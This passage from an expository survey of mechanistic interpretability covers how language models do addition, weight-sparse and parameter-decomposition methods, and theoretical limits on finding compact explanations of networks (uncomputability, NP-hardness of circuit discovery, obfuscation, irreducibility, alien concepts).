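In another model, Pythia, disabling 25 neurons per layer whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. Disabling randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy much less. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. These rules were already the main source of Pythia's accuracy when it first became good at arithmetic during training.

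In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how three similar models represent the numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a straight line and four circles fit the representations well. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 36 and 46, for instance, have the same position on the circle with period 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers call the whole structure a helix. Nine numbers specify a position on it, one for the line and two for each circle.

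Researchers tested whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, uses the helix to add. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with those for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Using only the values predicted by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-number summary of the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition, but it did worse than the standard summary on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

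Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as in the clock procedure for modular addition. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, for example, the model would add 216 degrees and 324 degrees. The total, 540 degrees, is one and a half turns and ends at 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention steps move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

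However, they couldn't isolate how the model combines the two helices into one for the sum. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities. This step distinguishes the clock from other ways of using circles, such as the pizza procedure, so their evidence is strong for the helix and the order of the stages but weaker for the trigonometry in the title.

### How the two accounts fit together

The heuristics and the helix are more compatible than the two titles suggest. Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found one path that estimates the total as about 92 and a separate path that computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. The only number within 4 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and a circle with period 10 conveniently represents a last digit.

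When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is only approximate.

Newer work provides evidence for a general procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of 12, although it represents months in a circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls this mechanism a general-purpose addition module. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a post on a personal website, reports reproducing the result with separate code. If the model uses the same module for months and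 weekdays, interfering with it should affect both, which would not follow from a rule that applied only to months.

Errors in addition may also have a short explanation. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and make mistakes when noise pushes it over a threshold. Claims about carrying need careful testing, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues had already found a carry feature in Llama that turned out to be spurious.

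Even an unstructured bag of heuristics is an algorithm under the definitions of Gurevich and Seiller. The procedure is to check which patterns match the sum, add up the support they give each possible answer, and output the answer with the most. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for a robust procedure such as column addition, which works on numbers of any length. Asking how many heuristics there are is more useful than asking whether they count as an algorithm.

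Llama's circuit covers sums up to 1,000, which about 500,000 pairs of numbers can produce. A description with one line for each of the 3,200 important neurons would be over 150 times shorter than a table of answers, but still far longer than the few lines needed for column addition. The lines would also be imprecise, because Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as fitting a pattern if the overlap was more than 60%. They tested the heuristics by disabling neurons, which doesn't show how well a program made of the heuristics alone would add.

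Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced neurons' inputs with formulas, but their description is long at that level of detail. They fitted 27 numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 numbers, to describe how GPT-J does 10,000 sums. A list of the 10,000 answers would be shorter. Their more general description, the helix, takes only a line or two to write down.

### Models trained to have small circuits

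Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily take part in many different computations.

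The researchers chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could without losing too much accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another identifies its type. When the string is about to end, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit diagram is complete, and it describes an algorithm in the everyday sense.

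Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, rather than counting the open brackets. This suggests that the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. As expected, the model wrote too few brackets on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment could also make the model write too many. These results are good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had tried.

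*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day of work. These are favourable cases, since they chose circuits that seemed simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace the most capable models.

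Ordinary models may not use the readable circuits found in sparse models. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with maps that translate activations to and from an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

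### Splitting the weights into pieces

Since arguing in 2023 that trained networks have short descriptions, Bushnaq has worked on methods for finding them in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

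Each piece measures how strongly its input matches one pattern, $v$, and writes another pattern, $u$, in proportion.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. The method looks for a split in which each token needs as few pieces as possible. It also requires the model to keep working when the unneeded pieces are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. This rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example, because switching on the pieces for other examples would spoil the output.

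The result has 9,972 pieces in use, and an average token needs 205 of them. The number of pieces active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 regardless of how much capacity the researchers gave the method, whereas the number of features in replacement models grew almost in proportion to capacity. This suggests that the number of pieces depends more on the network than on the researchers' settings.

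The next table compares how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

| Pieces switched on | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

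The 82% figure is little evidence about simplicity, because nothing has been left out for any particular token. The 8% to 12% figures are more relevant, though they make the loss sound worse than it is, since most improvement happens early in training. When the error rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, the model typically gives the right next token 21% to 27% less probability.

The full list of pieces is not yet clearly shorter than the weights. Each piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all 9,972 pieces take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the matrices. The account of what the model does on each token is shorter, because it needs only 205 pieces, which take between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

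The pieces can also interfere with one another. A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces found combinations that changed the output moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 320. A graph of 14 pieces was enough to predict the closing bracket on the prompt "< u , v", but it failed when such a search controlled the other pieces. For a slightly shorter version of the prompt, a graph built to withstand the search had 162 pieces.

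Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these graphs are not algorithms. A graph records how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that relates them, so calculating the output still requires running the original model. The method also minimises the length of the description of the weights used on each input, which is only a stand-in for the length of the description of the computation.

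Work on larger models has begun. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weights of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion of them, into pieces. They tie each piece to the features it reads or writes to narrow down the possible splits.

### Immature tools or no compact algorithm

The unexplained part of a language model might have a compact description that current tools can't find, or it might have none. Some gaps are clearly due to the tools. Attribution graphs are designed to leave out how attention works, so their failure on the multiple-choice question isn't evidence that the model lacks a short method for answering it. Bushnaq and colleagues' method covers attention, and it found pieces with recognisable roles that were spread across several parts of an attention step.

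More accurate descriptions have tended to be longer. Ameisen and colleagues improved their graphs by adding features, but with diminishing returns. A dictionary of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features would need 30 million lines, one for each feature, even without the connections between them. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

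We could test the two possibilities by measuring each explanation's error against its total length, including the dictionary. If the tools are immature, better methods should reduce the error without adding length, and the length should grow more slowly than the number of weights as models get bigger. If no compact description exists, different methods should reach the same limit, beyond which removing errors takes about as much space as listing them one by one. The stable number of pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' model is weak evidence that the tools are immature, but we would need the same measurement on models of many sizes.

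It would also help to hide a known algorithm in a network as large as a language model and see whether the tools recover it. Researchers have passed this kind of test with toy networks. If the tools reliably recover the hidden algorithm, their failures on real models become much better evidence that there is nothing compact to find, but those failures mean little if the tools miss it. Even a very long remainder wouldn't settle whether people can understand the model, because much of it could be stored facts.

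### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues defend trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They want an algorithm that is essentially equivalent to the whole network, and hope to build it by combining explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger and larger groups of inputs. They therefore insist that pieces not interfere with one another, although they don't know how much interference is acceptable. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that their approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

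Others are pursuing more limited goals. Gao and colleagues think understanding a leading model on all of its training text would take too many resources, so they suggest studying a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. They still hope to build a series of readable models that reaches the ability of GPT-3. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and present their findings as proof that particular mechanisms exist, not as a complete map of the model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the project more broadly in their 2025 commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

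How much of a model needs explaining depends on the purpose. Showing that a model never deceives anyone would require accounting for the unexplained part too, since the deception could come from there. Changing a known behaviour requires much less. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece of their model to make it complete emoticons such as ":)" with a surprised face, ":o", without understanding most of the rest. Further training on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, but the researchers had chosen those examples by finding where the model's output depended on that piece.

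## Descriptions that exist but may be impossible to find or understand

A large language model might have a short algorithmic description that nobody ever finds, or one that a computer finds but no person can follow. Neither would help people understand the model, so it matters how hard such descriptions are to find and whether people could follow them.

### Why no program finds every shortest description

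Suppose somebody writes a program, Shortest, that takes any file and returns the length of its shortest description. We could then write a second program that goes through all possible files in order, runs Shortest on each, and prints the first file whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. Such a file must exist, because there are infinitely many files but only finitely many descriptions of up to a million bits.

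The second program consists of Shortest and a few extra lines, perhaps 100,000 bits in all. But a program that prints a file is a description of that file. The file therefore has a description of 100,000 bits, although by assumption it has none below a million. This is a contradiction, so Shortest can't exist. (If Shortest were itself longer than a million bits, we could raise the limit to a trillion, which adds only a few digits.)

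We can't find the shortest program that prints the file by trying each one in turn, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. We can instead run them all side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed the file so far. This finds shorter descriptions over time, but we never learn whether an even shorter program will eventually print the file.

The argument rules out a method that works for every file, but it doesn't prevent us from finding a good description of a particular network. A good explanation rarely has to be the shortest. For example, the clock formula explains how some networks do modular addition, though nobody has shown that it is their shortest description. If we accept only descriptions that run within a time limit, a search through all of them would eventually finish. But there are about $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the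 search would take too much computation to be practical.

Showing that no short description exists is harder. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin considered a program that searches through all the proofs that follow from some set of axioms. It stops at the first proof that some particular file needs more than a million bits to describe, and prints that file. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the program takes far less than a million bits, so if it printed a file, it would itself be a short description of that file, and the proof would be wrong. Unless those axioms prove something false, then, no one can use them to prove that a particular network's weights have no description below a million bits. The counting argument shows that most long files have no such description, but not whether a particular file has one. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that some particular network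 has no compact description, the case will have to rest on evidence, or on a proof that considers only reasonably fast descriptions.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A search that is certain to finish may still take far too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how long it takes to find circuits in ordinary layered networks. They define a circuit as a set of neurons with all the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if, with every other neuron removed, it gives the same output as the whole network. Their basic question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size.

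A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible circuits, or about $2\times10^{90}$, so we can't try them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this search problem is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly for every network would also quickly solve a huge family of famously difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof disguises one of those difficult problems as a network. Suppose you know which pairs among 1,000 people have met, and want to find 20 people who have all met one another. There are about $3\times10^{41}$ groups of 20. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who have met, and two more. They choose the weights so that a group of $k$ people who have all met exists if and only if the network has a sufficient circuit of

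$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}+k+2$$

neurons. For 20 people that is 190 + 20 + 2, or 212. Anyone who could quickly find the circuit could quickly find the group.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many of the questions researchers ask about networks. The table gives their results for a network's behaviour on given inputs.

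| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons is sufficient? | Hard |
| Which few neurons change the output if we remove them or hold them at a fixed value? | Hard |
| Which few neurons produce another input's output if we copy their values from it? | Hard |
| Which few neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | Hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given group? | Hard, but feasible for small groups |
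| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs and not on another? | Easy |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Easy |

The last question is easy because we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is essential to it. But the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, often finds circuits of this kind when researchers hope for the smallest ones.

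The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. A network with a million neurons has about $3\times10^{53}$ circuits of ten neurons. Under another widely believed assumption, no method that works for every network has a running time that explodes only with the size of the circuit and grows modestly with the size of the network.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. No fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient one, or within whatever percentage of its size we choose, however small. This doesn't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as big as necessary, which would be good enough for many purposes.

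Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once. But a network that takes 100 values, each 0 or 1, has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, and no known shortcut always avoids checking them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits look right on the test data but fail elsewhere.

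### From the worst case to trained networks

All these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof were built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances rather than trained. Finding weights that fit a set of examples is also NP-hard, even for some networks with three neurons, but gradient descent still trains networks with billions of weights. Perhaps trained networks also have regularities that make their circuits easier to find.

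Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because current methods often disagree or find circuits that don't behave like the network. That evidence is not very strong, since disagreement between circuits doesn't always mean that the search has failed. In the Pythia models that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits with different connections were samples of the same mechanism.

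Finding a circuit isn't enough for an algorithmic description, because someone still has to work out what its neurons compute. It isn't always necessary either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in GPT-J's representation of numbers without first finding the smallest set of neurons that can add. Still, the hardness results mean we shouldn't expect a general-purpose tool with a guarantee. Researchers will need methods that exploit some particular property of trained networks, and it isn't yet clear which one.

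### Programs that hide their workings

Cryptographers design ciphers whose outputs have a short description that is hard to find. The code for a modern cipher, including its 128-bit key, fits into a few pages, but its outputs look like noise to anyone without the key. Those few pages are enough to describe a list of a billion outputs, yet as far as anyone knows, no feasible amount of computation could recover that description from the list.

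We can see a neural network's weights as well as its outputs, so program obfuscation is a closer comparison. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that the outputs stay the same but the code reveals as little as possible about the original. No obfuscator can hide everything about every program. But a weaker kind of obfuscation is possible under assumptions that many cryptographers find plausible. With this kind, if two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

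For example, one program might sort lists of ten numbers by mergesort and another by insertion sort, with the shorter program padded to the length of the longer. After both were obfuscated, you could read every line of either one, run it on any list and change any value inside it, and still not discover which method the programmer had used.

Small groups of ReLU neurons can act as logic gates, so we could turn the obfuscated program into a neural network. If the cryptographers' assumptions hold, some networks come from a short, readable program whose steps nobody can recover from the weights. Someone studying such a network would be no better off if we said it no longer carries out mergesort, on the grounds that no simple alignment map would find the half-sorted lists inside it. Its actual steps would then be the obfuscated ones, which are long and unreadable.

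Obfuscation shows that access to all the weights doesn't guarantee access to an explanation. But it is weak evidence about trained networks, because it requires a great deal of carefully designed machinery, and there is no known reason ordinary training would produce anything similar. Trained networks are messy, but so far researchers have found readable structure in many of the places they have looked.

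### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

We can test methods for finding explanations by applying them to a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Kording and Lillicrap later wrote the paper that argues against compact descriptions of trained networks.

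Others had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor. They ran the start of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For instance, an instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The table shows what the neuroscience methods found.

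| Method | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are essential to only one game | They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
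| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past to predict another's activity | Some real influences between parts | It missed a real influence and found a false one |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Signals for the clock and for reading and writing memory | They reveal little about how the chip processes information |

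Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the rest stopped only some of the games, and a researcher who didn't know the design might have wrongly concluded that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. None of the methods revealed the processor's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

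A system can have a short, exact algorithmic description that standard methods miss, even with complete and noise-free data. Researchers also study neural networks by removing parts, looking for units that respond to some property, and reducing activity to a few directions. If these methods find no algorithm in a network, it may still have one, and anything they do find may be as misleading as the Donkey Kong transistor.

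The lesson has limits. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can easily do this with a language model by giving it only sums. Jonas and Kording also expect that a correct hypothesis about the chip would be fairly easy to test once someone thought of it. Interchange interventions, which they didn't try, are designed for such tests.

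The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so even a complete description of the chip's transistors wouldn't explain why the barrels roll. In a trained network, the weights contain the equivalents of both the chip and the program, and nobody has labelled which is which.

### Systems without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to know its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many complex systems in nature are irreducible. Some critics of interpretability research argue that large AI systems acting in the world will be irreducible too, and that studying their insides therefore won't help predict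 their behaviour any better than running them.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends on its current value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are $2^8=256$ rules.

One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, and is irreducible for that reason. But its complete description takes only eight bits and is easy to follow. A system can therefore have a very short explanation of how it works even when there is no shortcut for predicting what it will do. Similarly, we understand the algorithm of a chess program that searches three moves ahead, but to find out which move it will make, we usually have to do the search.

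Irreducible systems can also allow some shortcuts. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler automata that correctly predict a blurred version of more complicated ones. Let $a$ be the starting row, $f$ the original rule, $g$ the simpler rule, and $C$ the operation that replaces each block of cells with a single cell. They required that

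$$C\big(f^{\,Tt}(a)\big)=g^{\,t}\big(C(a)\big)$$

for every starting row and every number of steps $t$, where $T$ is the number of original steps that each simpler step covers. Running the original and then blurring must give the same result as blurring first and then running the simpler rule. The condition for exact transformation in causal abstraction has the same form, with interventions added.

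Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if exactly one neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0. If we replace each block of three cells with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the new row follows rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both neighbours are also 1. If the original row contains nine consecutive ones that fill three blocks, only the middle block is still full after three steps. Rule 128 predicts exactly how solid stretches shrink but nothing else about the pattern, such as the scattered ones that now surround the middle block.

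Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether the search needed more computing power. Some simplifications are useless. The trivial one for rule 110 marks any block of five cells that reads 01010. That pattern can occur only in the starting row, so the simplified row is all zeros from the first step on. This prediction is always right but gives almost no information about the system. Rule 146 has a more useful simplification, but nobody has proved that the rule is irreducible. The results therefore establish that irreducible systems can have predictable high-level behaviour, but not that this behaviour will include what we care about.

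The argument from irreducibility is weaker still for a single run of a neural network. Each run takes a fixed number of steps, and pruned networks often give nearly the same outputs with much less arithmetic, so some shortcuts are possible. An explanation can also predict behaviour on many inputs at once. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would write too few brackets on long lists, then confirmed it by running the model.

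The argument is stronger when a model feeds its own output back thousands of times, or interacts with people and other programs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most circuit-discovery methods explain one generated token, and behaviour over many tokens remains hard to summarise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation of a model may not explain a larger system built from it, just as studying single birds may not explain a flock. In such cases we may have to run the system to learn what it does, even if we know exactly how the model works.

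### Explanatory optimism and alien concepts

Even if someone finds the algorithm inside a network, people may still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine uses from those a person understands. People can learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good teacher. Alien concepts are those that the machine's behaviour depends on but that no translation could make clear to people.

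The principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. The strong form covers everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. Under the principle, people can have plenty of time, concise explanations, and aids such as external memory, and they don't need to hold a whole model in mind at once.

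Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not prove the principle, but they point out that interpretability research would largely fail unless at least the weak form is true. This is a reason to investigate the principle, but not to believe it. They also draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are similarly universal as explainers. If so, a person could understand any other intelligence of the same class.

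But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person who carried out every multiplication in a language model by hand would know the next token but learn nothing about why the model produced it. The analogy would need a separate argument that understanding is universal too. The principle is also limited to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If the class were defined as the explanations that people can understand, the principle would be trivially true.

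People can clearly learn new concepts that they need to describe a neural network. McCracken and colleagues had to invent the approximate coset to describe what networks for modular addition have in common, and it takes only a few minutes to learn. Such examples are encouraging, but they are a biased sample, because a concept too alien to understand would look to researchers like an unlabelled feature or an unexplained error. The published successes therefore don't show how common such concepts are.

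Size may be a more ordinary obstacle. An algorithm with ten million steps could be too long for anyone to read, even if each step were clear. Similarly, no single engineer knows all of a modern operating system, but each part usually has someone who understands it, and the parts are separate enough for that to be useful. It is uncertain whether a network's algorithm divides as neatly, given how much the pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues can interfere with one another.

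### Explanations that only a machine can follow

Suppose a computer produces a ten-million-line program that is much shorter than a model's weights and correctly predicts the model's outputs and the effects of interventions on it. No person can follow the program as a whole. It is still an algorithm by the definitions of Gurevich and Seiller, and if it passes causal tests with suitably simple maps, there is good reason to say that the model implements it. A shorter algorithmic description of the model would therefore exist.

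Whether the long program is an explanation depends on what explanations are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only compressions that help someone understand, so the program might not qualify. Adolfi and colleagues cite a more practical standard, that an explanation should make questions easy to answer. The program would meet this standard if we could use it to find out quickly which kinds of request make the model give false answers and which change to the weights would prevent them, even if nobody could read the whole program.

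People could also check such a program without understanding it. They could choose interventions that the computer hadn't been given and compare the program's predictions with the results. A computer can check a formal proof about the model, as in the work by Gross and colleagues on compact proofs. But even if every prediction is correct, the tested interventions can miss a rare and dangerous behaviour, and a proof guarantees only the statement that somebody thought to prove.

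An explanation that only a machine can read has to improve on the weights, because a computer can already follow those. It has to be shorter, or answer questions that would otherwise require running the model an enormous number of times. Engineers could use such an explanation to predict and repair a model's behavior, even if they still didn't understand the model.
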